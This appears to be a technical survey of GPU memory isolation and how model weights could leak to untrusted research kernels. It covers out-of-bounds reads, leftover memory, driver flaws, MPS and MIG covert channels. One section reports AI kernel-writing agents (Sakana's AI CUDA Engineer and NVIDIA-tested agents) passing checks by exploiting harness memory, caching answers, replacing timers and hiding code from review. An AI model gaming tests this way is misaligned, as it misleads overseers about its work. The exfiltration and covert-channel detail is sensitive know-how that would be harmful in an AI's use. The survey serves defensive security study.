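Suppose the allocator has placed two tensors directly next to each other in one segment. The first holds intermediate results that a researcher's kernel is meant to read, and the second holds a layer's weights. Each is a 1,024 by 2,048 matrix in bf16, which uses two bytes per number, so each has 2,097,152 elements and takes up 4,194,304 bytes, or 4 MiB.

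The elements of the first tensor have the numbers 0 to 2,097,151. A kernel finds element *i* by adding 2 × *i* bytes to the tensor's starting address. If it asks for element 2,097,152, it gets

start + 2 × 2,097,152 = start + 4,194,304,

which is the address of element 0 of the second tensor. The load returns the layer's first weight. A kernel that continued for another 2,097,151 elements would read the whole layer.

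The same mistake in Python would fail, because PyTorch checks the index against the tensor's size and rejects one that is too large. The kernel has only the tensor's starting address, and the whole segment is mapped, so the GPU raises no error.

Real tensors are not always adjacent in memory. Their positions depend on their sizes, the order in which the program created and freed other tensors, and the allocator's version and settings. If the weights are elsewhere in the context, the kernel needs a different index, which CPU code can calculate from the difference between the two tensors' addresses.

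Deleting the weights in Python may not remove them from the GPU's memory. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) notes that PyTorch may keep freed memory for reuse. That memory stays mapped and still holds the weights until something overwrites it. An operator who wants to run an untrusted kernel after unloading a model would do better to end the process and start a new one.

### Masks and memory faults

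Triton programmers usually use a mask to keep a kernel from accessing memory past the end of an array. A Triton kernel works on a block of positions at a time, for example 1,024. The mask is a list of true or false values, one per position, that the programmer can give to each load, and the GPU skips the positions marked false. Programmers usually create the mask by comparing each position with the array's length, *n*, which the CPU code passes in.

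Like the check against *n* in the CUDA addition kernel, the mask is there only if the kernel's author writes it. Triton does not compare *n* with the tensor's real size either. In the example above, a caller could pass an *n* of 4,194,304 instead of 2,097,152, and a kernel with a normal mask would read both tensors. Reviewing the kernel alone would not reveal the problem.

Separate tools can add checks that the author left out, but they are not part of a normal launch.

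When a kernel reads an unmapped address, CUDA reports an illegal memory access and the context becomes unusable. Later GPU calls from the process also fail, so the researcher has to restart the process and reload the model.

Guessing addresses is a poor way to look for weights, because one wrong guess ends the job and leaves an error message. Faults offer little protection against a kernel that stays within mapped memory. An author who knows the addresses doesn't have to guess, and a kernel that reads slightly too far but stays within a PyTorch segment doesn't cause a fault.

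### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Automated kernel writers have found unintended uses for a shared process without being asked to. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote CUDA kernels and a test program checked and timed them. The system used the best kernels as the starting point for the next round. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch versions.

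Outsiders could not reproduce the speeds. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found the reason after looking through some of the kernels. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana then acknowledged that the AI CUDA Engineer had sometimes evaded the check for correct results through what it called a "memory exploit" in the test program.

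The quoted statement does not explain the exploit, but the Stanford group behind KernelBench, the test problems Sakana used, has described a trick that fits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists generated kernels that do nothing and still pass, because the test program reads their output from the same memory region that holds the reference answer.

Memory reuse is one way this could happen. The test program computes the correct answer with PyTorch and later frees some of the memory. The candidate then allocates an output tensor without clearing it and gets the same memory, which still holds the correct answer. The comparison succeeds even though the candidate's kernel does no work.

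A kernel that benefits in this way returns an array that PyTorch gave it, which happens to contain another function's data. It never reads out of bounds. If the earlier data had been a layer of weights, the researcher would have received those instead.

Sakana later revised its methods. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out problems with known flaws. Many of the false gains were unrelated to memory. In one problem the correct answer was always the same constant, so the model's kernel wrote the constant and appeared to run 124 times faster.

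Another kernel that Lange and colleagues print shows how easily a broken bounds check can be missed. It multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and they include it because the PyTorch version was needlessly slow, which made the kernel look 51 times faster. They do not mention that its bounds check fails to prevent out-of-bounds writes. A comment in the code reads "Write only if in bounds, but use no divergent branch", but the line below it always writes. The check only chooses between writing the result, if the position is inside the matrix, and writing zero, if it is outside.

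The kernel handles columns in groups of 128. With 4,096 columns, the groups fit exactly. With 4,100 columns, the last group would extend 124 positions past the end of the row. For most rows, the kernel would then write zeros over the start of the next row, and for the last row it would write 124 zeros into whatever followed the matrix in memory. KernelBench tested each problem at only one size, so a kernel with this fault could pass every time.

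### Audits of AI-written kernels in 2026

Sakana published an archive of about 30,000 kernels from the original project. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own system with this archive. It reviewed the fastest kernel for each problem and, if that kernel cheated or only called PyTorch, moved on to the next fastest.

Cheating also occurs with newer models. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA had AI agents optimise 235 problems on a Blackwell B200 and flagged 14.5% of their submissions. Some agents saved the answer from the first run and returned it during the timed runs, using the tensor's memory address to recognise the problem. The team then moved the data by 256 bytes before each run to prevent this. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of cheating during training. In one, the model called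 the standard PyTorch operation and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it.

Honest mistakes are more common than cheating. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) rechecked 2,638 AI-written Triton kernels that another project's tests had accepted. They found at least one fault in 62.1%, and 39.5% would fail under any rounding allowance. Most of that 39.5% had replaced an infinity or an invalid number with an ordinary one, which few users would notice. Without the test for this fault, 8.7% of the kernels would still have failed.

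None of these figures measures how often kernels read weights they should not. Lin and colleagues were looking for false speed, and Shah and Shrestha for wrong results. A kernel that computes the right answer and also reads a neighbouring layer could pass both checks. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two language models judged 453 apparently successful kernels. The paper's term "memory hack" can mislead, because it means a kernel that uses less memory by computing something incorrectly.

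The audits show that passing the usual acceptance tests is weak evidence of what a kernel does. They also show that a system rewarded for speed will use whatever it can reach in the process, including a saved answer or the clock that times the kernel.

Benchmark designers have started to separate scoring from the kernels being tested. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels inside a complete AI framework but runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes, where a kernel cannot alter them. The weights remain in the same process as the kernel because it still has to work with the rest of the model.

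### Python code in the same process

A strong objection to worrying about kernels here is that a researcher who can run Python in the model's process can take the weights without one, as the malicious extension described earlier could. PyTorch has standard functions to list a model's parameters, copy them to the CPU and save them to a file, and researchers use these every day to save their work. Inspecting every kernel but not the Python around it would leave this easier route open.

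The cheating agents' behavior supports the objection. They controlled both the kernels and the surrounding code, and many of their tricks used the surrounding code. Lin and colleagues caught submissions that moved work to background threads or replaced the function that measured time. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which the CPU code unpacked and loaded while the program ran, so that a review of the source would miss it.

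The objection is right that a researcher with full access to the process can already take the weights without a custom kernel, but a kernel could make the theft harder for an operator to notice. Saving the weights from Python involves large copies through the driver, which monitoring software could record. A kernel could instead hide a few weights in each of its normal results. The theft would be slower, but the program would make the same launches and copies as before.

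The objection also does not apply where people can send data but not code. The remote user in Guo and colleagues' experiment could not run Python on the server, so they could get in only through a faulty kernel. An organisation could put its researchers in a similar position by accepting kernels from them while controlling all the CPU code itself. Its program would load the model, choose the arguments, launch the kernel and decide where the results went.

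Accepting only the GPU code is difficult because researchers normally submit it together with CPU code. The kernel files that Lange and colleagues print also contain the C++ function that launches each kernel. A Triton kernel is part of a Python file, and importing the file runs any other code in it. The organisation would have to compile the kernel somewhere without access to the weights and pass only the GPU code to the model's process.

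Once the organisation had done so, the kernel would be the only untrusted code left in the same process as the weights, so its memory accesses would matter a great deal. The kernel would still share a page table with the model. Even if the organisation passed it only the address of one harmless tensor, the kernel could add 4,194,304 to that address and read the next tensor.

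## Tests of isolation between separate processes on one GPU

If the weights are in a different process, adding 4,194,304 to an address no longer leads to them, because the researcher's kernel uses a different page table. For example, if the model's first layer occupies physical page 7,000, the model's page table has an entry for that page, but no address the researcher's kernel tries can reach it because the researcher's page table has no such entry. Knowing the physical page number wouldn't help, because an ordinary load can't specify one.

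When two processes take turns on a GPU, the hardware changes page tables at each switch. A contributor to *CUDA contexts*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that each context has its own page-table pointer and that the GPU discards its stored address translations when it switches. If it kept them, a translation from the model's turn might send a researcher's load to the model's memory.

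Data can still cross between processes even when every ordinary load obeys this rule. Memory may still hold one process's data when it is reassigned to another, and the driver may put the wrong page in a page table. MPS also makes processes share parts of the GPU that they would otherwise use in turn. Researchers have tested all three routes, though seldom with model weights as the target.

### Uncleared memory in early studies

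When a process exits, the driver takes back its device memory and can give the same physical pages to another process. The second process has valid page-table entries for those pages, so an ordinary load returns the first process's data if nothing has overwritten it.

If the process holding the example 30 GB model exits and a research job then allocates 70 GB on the same 80 GB card, at least 20 GB of the allocation must come from pages that held the model. On a system that did not clear memory, the job could read the model data left in those pages without any out-of-bounds access.

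*Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) cites two 2014 studies that found the driver on older NVIDIA systems did not erase device memory after a kernel ended. Lee and colleagues used the leftover data to steal web pages that a browser had drawn, and Maurice and colleagues studied GPUs in virtual machines.

Zhu and colleagues also found data left in registers. They were testing PixelVault, a proposal to keep encryption keys safe in GPU registers. Its designers believed that nobody could recover the registers' contents after a kernel ended. Zhu and colleagues recovered them with a modified version of NVIDIA's debugger, but only while another kernel from the same process was still running. Their cards were from the Fermi and Kepler generations, at least three generations before Volta, so the result is weak evidence about current GPUs.

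### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a similar leak in a much smaller memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) calls it "local memory", a term from OpenCL, a programming framework that works on many vendors' GPUs. This is the on-chip scratch memory that CUDA calls shared memory, not the per-thread local memory in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

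Kernels often copy small tiles of a matrix into scratch memory because they reuse the same numbers. On the affected GPUs, the tiles stayed there after the kernel ended. The next kernel could read them before writing anything of its own, even if it belonged to another process.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested whether one process could read another's data from a GPU's scratch memory. They ran two programs in separate processes. One filled the scratch memory with a known value, and the other looked for that value. They ran the test on devices from seven vendors.

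| Vendor | Test result | Vendor's position in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak | Confirmed; still investigating fixes |
| Apple | Leak | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Only zeros, but Google saw the leak on other devices | Fix released in December 2023 |
| Arm | Some values other than zero | Not affected; Arm said the values were not a leak |
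| Intel | Only zeros | No reply |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros | Not affected |

CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, tracks the flaw as CVE-2023-4969 and reports that the testers did not see the leak on NVIDIA devices. According to the timeline in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a blog post on the same work, NVIDIA confirmed on 29 September 2023 that the flaw did not affect it. The independent evidence is thin because the tests included only one NVIDIA card, a consumer GeForce RTX 4070. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier studies of NVIDIA leaks may have made the company aware of the problem.

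The amount of data depended on the size of the scratch memory. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB each:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes,

or about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran. The test model had about 33 layers, and 33 × 5.5 MB comes to the 181 MB that Sorensen and Khlaaf report for each query.

Only part of the leaked data was weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate that an attacker could take about 2.5 MB of weights per layer, or roughly 80 MB in a full pass through the model. The model's seven billion weights, stored at about five bits each, took up more than 4 GB, so the leak exposed less than 2% of them per pass. Sorensen and Khlaaf say this was too little to reconstruct the computation. More queries might not have helped much, since a finished kernel leaves behind only the last tiles it used, and these could be the same each time.

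The researchers instead recovered the text of the model's answers. The victim was using llama.cpp, a program for running language models, with a publicly available model. The leaked weights were enough to identify the model, so the attacker could download a complete copy. The attacker then needed only the input to the model's last layer, which was about 4 KB and fitted entirely in scratch memory. Combining this input with the public weights gave each word of the answer. The recovered text had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow.

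For the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf had to change the victim's software, llama.cpp. Its matrix-vector function did not keep the whole input in scratch memory, so they replaced it with a more conventional one. They believed a more complex attack would have worked on the original function.

LeftoverLocals exposed on-chip scratch memory but not the full weight tensors in device memory, so an attacker could have obtained only fragments, not a complete secret model. However, it did leak data between processes, including those in different Docker containers, which many organisations use to separate jobs on a server.

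### Fixes for the scratch-memory leak

To prevent this leak, scratch memory has to be cleared in the same uninterrupted operation as the kernel that used it. An open-source driver for AMD cards already cleared it with a separate kernel, but Sorensen and Khlaaf found that another process's kernel could run between the two and read the data first.

Programmers can also make each kernel erase its scratch memory before it ends. This is difficult because the compiler may remove writes that appear to have no purpose, and because much of the code is inside optimised libraries that few users can change.

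AMD addressed the leak with a new operating mode, which it began to release in May 2024. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the mode stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. It is off by default because it can slow the GPU down, and an administrator has to turn it on. For servers without virtual machines, AMD lists version 6.2.4 of its ROCm software for the MI300X, a data-centre card, and version 6.3.1 for the older MI250. An organisation that runs research kernels beside a model on these cards could install every update and still have the leak if nobody turned the mode on.

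### What NVIDIA drivers clear, and when

The forum thread *CUDA contexts* includes a small test of leftover device memory on an NVIDIA V100 with 32 GB and CUDA 11.4. One program filled 31 GB with the byte value 33 and exited. A second run allocated the same amount without clearing it, copied it to the CPU and searched for 33. The search found no match over several runs.

This is good evidence that something cleared at least part of the memory. Random leftover data would contain the value 33 about once every 256 bytes, so searching even a few megabytes should have found thousands of matches. However, the search may not have covered all 31 GB. The posted code counts bytes with a 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed about 2.1 billion, so the program may have stopped after the first 2 GB.

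The test also doesn't show when the driver clears the memory. The driver could erase pages as soon as a process exits or wait until it gives them to another process, and the test result would be the same. If the driver waits, a model's weights might stay in DRAM for days after the model stops running, where a fault in the driver or the hardware could expose them.

The contributor who ran the device memory test could not cite a guarantee from NVIDIA that a later program will never see earlier data. NVIDIA's response to LeftoverLocals concerned scratch memory, not device memory. The public tests suggest that, with current NVIDIA drivers, a new process does not normally receive the old contents of device memory, and a new kernel does not normally find another process's data in scratch memory. Each test covered only one card, and neither was an H100 or a Blackwell card.

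The tests also don't cover memory that PyTorch reuses within a process. An operator who wants more certainty can overwrite the weights before freeing their memory, which at peak speed takes about as long as reading them once.

### A subverted driver

The driver writes the page tables, so the separation between them depends on it. Zhu and colleagues showed what a modified driver could expose by altering NVIDIA's driver in memory while the operating system was using it. They changed the function that handles a program's requests to make its own CPU memory available to the GPU. The driver normally checks that the program may use that memory, but a secret sequence of calls made the altered driver skip the check.

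An ordinary program could then have any page of CPU memory added to its GPU page table, including pages that belonged to the operating system or other processes. Its GPU kernel could read and write these pages with normal instructions. The GPU raised no error because the page-table entries were valid. In one demonstration, a kernel gave a process more privileges by editing the operating system's record of them. In another, a kernel rewrote a different process's code, which the CPU had marked as read-only.

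Modern computers have a second check on such access, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts which parts of CPU memory a device can reach. Several major Linux distributions of the time left it off by default. Zhu and colleagues also bypassed it in strict mode, in which the system removes permissions one at a time. They deleted a permission from the IOMMU's table but kept a copy in its cache, where it lasted over a day on a machine with little network traffic. Linux's default mode for an active IOMMU blocked this attack by regularly emptying the whole cache, but an attacker with enough access could switch to strict mode by changing one variable.

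The attacker first had to load a module into the operating system, if only briefly. Someone who can do that could probably take the weights in simpler ways. Zhu and colleagues presented the attack mainly as a way to stay hidden afterwards, since security tools rarely inspect GPU page tables.

They targeted CPU memory and did not try to read another process's device memory. The same driver also writes the entries that map device memory, so a similar change could presumably map the model's weights into a research process. The attack they demonstrated could already reach any copies of the weights, or a decryption key, in the CPU memory of the model's process.

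Zhu and colleagues also put their own code on one of the small processors that manage an NVIDIA card. These processors could copy data to and from GPU and CPU memory by physical address, without using any program's page table. The full attack worked with an open-source driver on a Fermi card. NVIDIA began requiring signed code for these processors with the Maxwell generation. Zhu and colleagues expected this to make the attack much harder or impossible.

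### Driver flaws in 2025 and 2026

An attacker who cannot load a module might get similar power from a driver bug. NVIDIA fixes such bugs regularly, and at least four of its bulletins between July 2025 and May 2026 included a flaw that could disclose information.

| NVIDIA bulletin | Example of a flaw | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | An attacker could access memory outside the permitted bounds | Disclosure, tampering, crashes |
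| October 2025 | A malicious virtual machine could make the software that shares the GPU use an uninitialised pointer | Disclosure, tampering, crashes, higher privileges, running code |
| January 2026 | A malicious virtual machine could make that software access memory after freeing it | The same as October 2025 |
| May 2026 | A user could get improper access to GPU resources | The same as October 2025 |

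The July flaw, CVE-2025-23277, was in the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's privileges. A notice by the UAE Cyber Security Council lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10. The October and January examples, from NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) and *Security Bulletin* (2026), affect NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, so putting the researcher in a separate virtual machine does not remove the risk. One round of fixes from 2025 covered nine flaws, five of them rated high, according to heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*.

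The May 2026 round was larger, with 15 flaws listed in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026). One of them, CVE-2026-24190, is the improper access to GPU resources in the table. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, places it in the same privileged part of the driver. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) lists drivers before 595.71.05 and 580.159.03 as affected and includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that recorded no exploitation.

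TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that most of these flaws were "high-severity", including one rated 8.8 out of 10, but Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 as low. Cybersecurity Help says they are exploited through local access, which may explain its low ratings, but a researcher who runs jobs on the machine already has that access.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198* describes an error in the Linux driver that an "advanced attacker" could use to leak sensitive memory, with limited exposure. Cybersecurity Help adds that the attacker must already have high privileges.

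None of these short descriptions establishes that anyone read another process's weights. "GPU resources" could include another context's memory, or it could mean something less useful for stealing weights. The bulletins do show that flaws are common in the software that separates processes, which is consistent with RAND's assumption that attackers know of some flaws that defenders have not found.

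Most attacks on the driver would probably start from CPU code, since a GPU kernel cannot normally make system calls. Accepting only compiled kernels from researchers would prevent many of these attacks, even if the kernels were malicious.

### Faults that spread between MPS clients

MPS separates processes less than ordinary time-sharing does. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread between MPS clients in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*. They deliberately caused faults in one client and watched whether another survived. They checked their classification of faults on RTX A6000, L40, A100 and H100 cards.

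The researchers found nine kinds of fatal memory fault that a program could trigger, two of them only through the driver's debugging interface. Seven of the nine killed every client on the GPU. So did all five kinds of execution error they tested, such as an illegal instruction. The other two memory faults came from the copy engine, the hardware that moves data, and affected only one client because each client has a separate scheduling group for copies.

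The GPU schedules work in groups, which normally take turns running. An ordinary process has its own group, but MPS puts all its clients' kernels in the same group so that they can run at the same time. After a fatal fault, the driver's recovery software shuts down the whole group. For execution errors, the hardware does not report which client was responsible.

Liu and colleagues describe MPS as placing all clients in a single shared CUDA context, which seems to conflict with NVIDIA's claim that clients have isolated address spaces, since a context outside MPS has one address space. Both descriptions can be true if the clients share scheduling and error recovery but keep separate page tables. Two details from Liu and colleagues support this reading. They list "address spaces", in the plural, among the contents of the shared context, and their repair can change the faulting client's mapping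 of a page without changing another client's.

Suppose a research kernel reads an address that its own page table does not map:

1. The GPU finds no valid entry, so the load returns no data.
2. The hardware reports the fault to the driver, which decides that it is fatal.
3. The recovery software shuts down the scheduling group that the research kernel shares with the model.
4. Both processes lose their work on the GPU.

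The crash spreads to the model, but it doesn't give the research kernel any weights. Liu and colleagues measured crashes and did not test whether one client could read another's data. The main evidence that it can't is still NVIDIA's documentation.

The researchers also built a mechanism to contain memory faults. It redirects the bad access to an empty dummy page, pauses the faulting client and then ends it. In a test on an A6000, a language model with 14 billion weights kept serving requests with no visible drop in speed while another client on the GPU crashed. Without the mechanism, the model crashed too. The redirected access cannot reveal other clients' data because the dummy page is separate from that data.

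A standby process outside MPS handled recovery from execution errors. It had the same physical copy of the weights mapped into its own address space and resumed service after 355 milliseconds, compared with 5.5 seconds when it had to reload the weights from CPU memory. This arrangement weakens confidentiality because a second process can read the weights at all times.

NVIDIA has since released a partial fix of its own. Liu and colleagues report that, starting with driver r610, MPS can keep one client's execution errors from spreading to others if the administrator gives each client a fixed set of compute units. Clients then cannot use units that others leave idle.

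### Failed reads across contexts

An operator can test isolation directly by giving a research kernel the address of a weight in the model's process and having the kernel try to read it. The forum thread suggests this kind of test and predicts an error. An error would show that the researcher's context did not map that address at that moment, on that card and driver.

A load that succeeds is harder to interpret, because the same address may also be valid in the research process, and the kernel may have read that process's own data. To avoid a false alarm, the tester should first put a recognisable value in the model's memory and then check whether the kernel reads that value.

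The direct test also covers only live memory and a correct page table. It does not check for old data in scratch memory, registers or pages that the model's process has released. It does not show what would happen if the driver had a flaw or a hardware fault flipped a bit in the page table. It also does not detect weights that the model's process has shared through a handle, because those appear at a different address.

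The result applies only to the way the processes shared the GPU during the test. Processes that take turns have separate contexts, while MPS clients share one, so an organisation that plans to use MPS has to repeat the test under MPS. It should use a spare GPU, because the expected error would also shut down any model sharing the GPU with the test.

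## Timing measurements across Multi-Instance GPU partitions

Under MPS, a research kernel and a model run on the same compute units, cache and memory controllers, and separate page tables keep their data apart. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) also divides the hardware between instances, so a program in one instance gets what looks like a smaller GPU of its own. Two studies have found parts of the chip where activity in one instance still changes how fast programs run in another.

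### What MIG divides

NVIDIA's *Concepts* describes MIG in terms of slices. A memory slice is about an eighth of the GPU's memory, along with the memory controllers and the share of the L2 cache that go with it. (The L2 is the large cache that all compute units normally share.) A compute slice is about a seventh of the compute units. The administrator combines slices into a GPU instance, choosing from a fixed list of sizes. These are the main ones for an A100 with 80 GB:

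| GPU instance | Share of memory and L2 cache | Share of compute units | Maximum per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1/8 | 1/7 | 7 |
| 2g.20gb | 2/8 | 2/7 | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 4/8 | 3/7 | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4/8 | 4/7 | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | All | All | 1 |

The 30 GB example model fits in a 40 GB instance. An administrator could give the model the 4g.40gb instance and the researchers the 3g.40gb one, which together use the whole card.

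NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says each instance has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". According to NVIDIA, each on-chip network port, L2 cache bank, memory controller and DRAM address bus belongs to a single instance.

An administrator can divide a GPU instance into compute instances. Each compute instance has its own compute units but shares the GPU instance's memory and cache. If an organisation put the model and the research kernel in two compute instances of one GPU instance, their data would be in the same memory slices, and the page tables would have to keep it separate, as with any two processes.

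Compute instances and GPU instances also differ in what they let programs share on purpose. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, programs can use CUDA IPC between compute instances but not between GPU instances. NVIDIA has supported peer access between MIG instances on the same GPU since driver R570, but its one-line entry on this support does not specify which processes may use it. Elsewhere in CUDA, peer access requires a process that can use both devices, so an operator would be wise to give each research process access to only one instance.

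MIG also isolates crashes better than MPS. NVIDIA lists error isolation as a feature of MIG but not of MPS, so a research kernel that reads an unmapped address should not crash a model in another MIG instance.

### A translation cache that MIG left whole

NVIDIA's list of the parts that MIG divides does not include the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), the GPU's small caches of recent address translations. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) investigated whether MIG divides them.

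NVIDIA publishes no details of its TLBs, so the researchers had to work out the design by experiment. Their method relied on the GPU not checking stored translations against the page table. They let the GPU store a translation, changed the matching page-table entry in device memory, made the GPU use other pages, and then accessed the original address again. If the GPU went to the old location, the translation was still in a TLB, and if it went to the new one, the other pages had displaced the translation. By repeating this with different pages and compute units, they found the size of each TLB and which compute units used it.

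They studied six cards, two of which, the A30 and the A100, support MIG. Both have three levels of TLB:

| Level | Entries | Compute units that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 for data and 16 for instructions | A neighbouring pair |
| 2 | 2,048 | One cluster, which always belongs to a single GPU instance |
| 3 | 4,096 in two halves, each with an 8-entry overflow buffer | All of them |

Zhang and colleagues found that MIG left the third level undivided. With MIG on, that level kept the same size and structure, and programs in different instances could evict each other's translations.

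This affected only the speed of loads and did not let one instance use another's translations to read that instance's memory. A load took fewer than 850 clock cycles if any TLB held its translation, and almost always more than 1,250 if none did.

Zhang and colleagues used the difference to build a covert channel between two cooperating programs. The sender disturbs one half of the third-level TLB to send a 0 and the other half to send a 1. The receiver, in a different instance, times its own loads to see which half has slowed. Neither program needs special privileges, but the sender must already have the data. The researchers' example of a sender is a trojan hidden in a machine-learning framework to steal trained models.

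They tested the channel on an A30 in their laboratory and on an A100 rented from a commercial provider, Puzl Cloud, where they controlled all three tenants of the card. These were the highest speeds:

| Conditions | Rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A30, laboratory | 31.47 kbit/s | 0.21% |
| A100, no other work on the card | 31.36 kbit/s | 0.23% |
| A100, a third tenant training a model | 31.30 kbit/s | 0.22% |
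| A100, the sender's own instance training a model | 25.42 kbit/s | 0.47% |

The third tenant's training made almost no difference because ordinary programs rarely need the third level. The second level can hold translations for 2,048 × 16 pages of 2 MB each, or 64 GB, and no instance on these cards had more than 40 GB.

Heavy use of the third-level TLB is therefore a warning sign, and Zhang and colleagues built a defence around it. A program in a spare instance monitors misses in the third-level TLB and, when there are too many, floods it with traffic until the receiver can no longer detect a signal. In their test, this stopped the channel without slowing another tenant's training run of about 79 minutes. The defence takes up one instance and uses some extra power. For a lasting fix, NVIDIA would have to divide the third level in hardware.

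The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA told them it had opened a ticket for its development team, and they had heard nothing more by the time they published. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) cites a later NVIDIA document for the claim that Hopper, the H100's generation, mitigates the TLB side channel, but reports no test of that claim.

### Memory barriers on the H100

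Gu and colleagues instead tested the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. They tried reads, writes and a range of driver operations in one H100 instance and checked whether any of them pushed data out of another instance's share of the cache. Only destroying a CUDA context did, and it emptied the L2 cache of every instance on the GPU, but programs destroy contexts too rarely for an attacker to learn much from this.

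The researchers found a leak in memory barriers. A barrier is an instruction that makes a thread finish its earlier memory operations before starting later ones. The researchers ran a kernel that did nothing but count in one instance and attached NVIDIA's profiler to it. With the other instance idle, the profiler recorded about 1,000 barrier requests in the cache. When a program in the other instance launched kernels in a loop, the number rose to about 42,000, although the counting kernel contained no barriers.

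Barriers issued in one instance evidently reached the cache of the others. A program can cause this without containing any barriers, because the driver issues them when the program launches a kernel, makes certain calls to copy, clear or free memory, or creates or destroys a context.

The profiler normally requires privileges that an attacker would lack, so Gu and colleagues looked for the same effect in the timing of loads. When about 12,000 threads loaded data from the cache at once, ordinary loads took 0.6% longer on average while the other instance was launching kernels, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. They also timed a special form of load, which the compiler uses where a program needs strict ordering. These loads took 0.7% longer, or about 11 cycles on top of roughly 1,570, and the measurements with and without launches hardly overlapped.

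An attacker can therefore watch when a program in another instance launches kernels. Language models launch a great many. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, made about 19,000 launches while answering one prompt, and the gaps between launches depend on the operations the model performs. Gu and colleagues used these patterns against several kinds of application:

| Application in the other instance | What the attacker inferred | Result |
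|---|---|---|
| One of 20 language models | Which model it was | F1 score of 94.28% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | The exact number of tokens in its answer, from 30 to 100 | 97.4% accuracy |
| A search through one of five social networks | Which network it was | F1 score of 98.4% |

The F1 score falls with both missed and false identifications. To identify language models, the researchers recorded 300 three-second traces of each model with varied prompts and trained a small neural network to tell the models apart. Counting tokens, which are words or parts of words, was simpler. The model generates one token at a time, so the dense pattern of launches lasts longer when the answer is longer.

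The token counts apply when the model handles one prompt at a time. If it answers several prompts together, the attacker may see a set of answer lengths without knowing which prompt each belongs to. Prompt length was also harder to infer for some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, because they process the prompt very quickly.

The attack worked on an H200 as well as the H100. On the A100 and A30, barriers also slowed loads in other instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger a barrier, so two accomplices could still communicate but an attacker could not spy on an ordinary program's launches. The results were the same across driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025. The researchers could not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported both.

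### Fixes and NVIDIA's reply

The owner of the model could rent a second instance and run a program there that issues barriers at random to hide the signal in noise. Putting the extra barriers in the model's own code would avoid the cost of a second instance, but barriers slow memory access much more inside their own instance than outside it. The owner could also merge the model's many short kernels into a few long ones, so that the attacker has little to measure. Gu and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of engineering work, especially if the model depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

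They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it private until October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper cards, but said that Blackwell has stronger isolation between instances, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. Neither study tested this on a Blackwell card.

### What a timing signal reveals about weights

The results of both studies concern what an attacker can infer about a program's activity and what an accomplice can send. No kernel in either study loaded data from another instance's memory.

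Kernel launch times are a poor way to learn a model's weights because they depend mainly on the model's architecture and the length of the text. Two versions of a model with the same architecture but different weights would launch much the same kernels on matrices of the same size, so an attacker would struggle to tell the versions apart, let alone recover their weights. The classifier can also identify only models it was trained on, which would not include a company's secret model.

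Launch patterns may still offer clues to the model's architecture, which a thief needs as well as the weights. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues used the third-level TLB to learn a different detail, the machine-learning framework in use. From the first 30 seconds of a training run, they identified which of six frameworks was running, with no mistakes.

The weights themselves are in greater danger if an attacker also has code running in the model's process. Suppose an operator runs the model in one GPU instance, with no network access, and gives researchers another instance with fewer restrictions. A poisoned package in the model's process could read the weights with ordinary code but would have no obvious way to get them out. A covert channel would let it pass them to a program in the researchers' instance, which could send them on. Tools that watch files, handles and network connections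 in the model's process would record nothing unusual. The amount of data the package could send depends on the channel's speed.

### How long 30 GB would take

The example model contains

30 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 = 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

A sender would need about 7.6 years (2.4 × 10⁸ seconds) at 1 kbit/s, or 2.8 days at 1 Mbit/s. The measured channels fall between these two speeds or close to the lower one.

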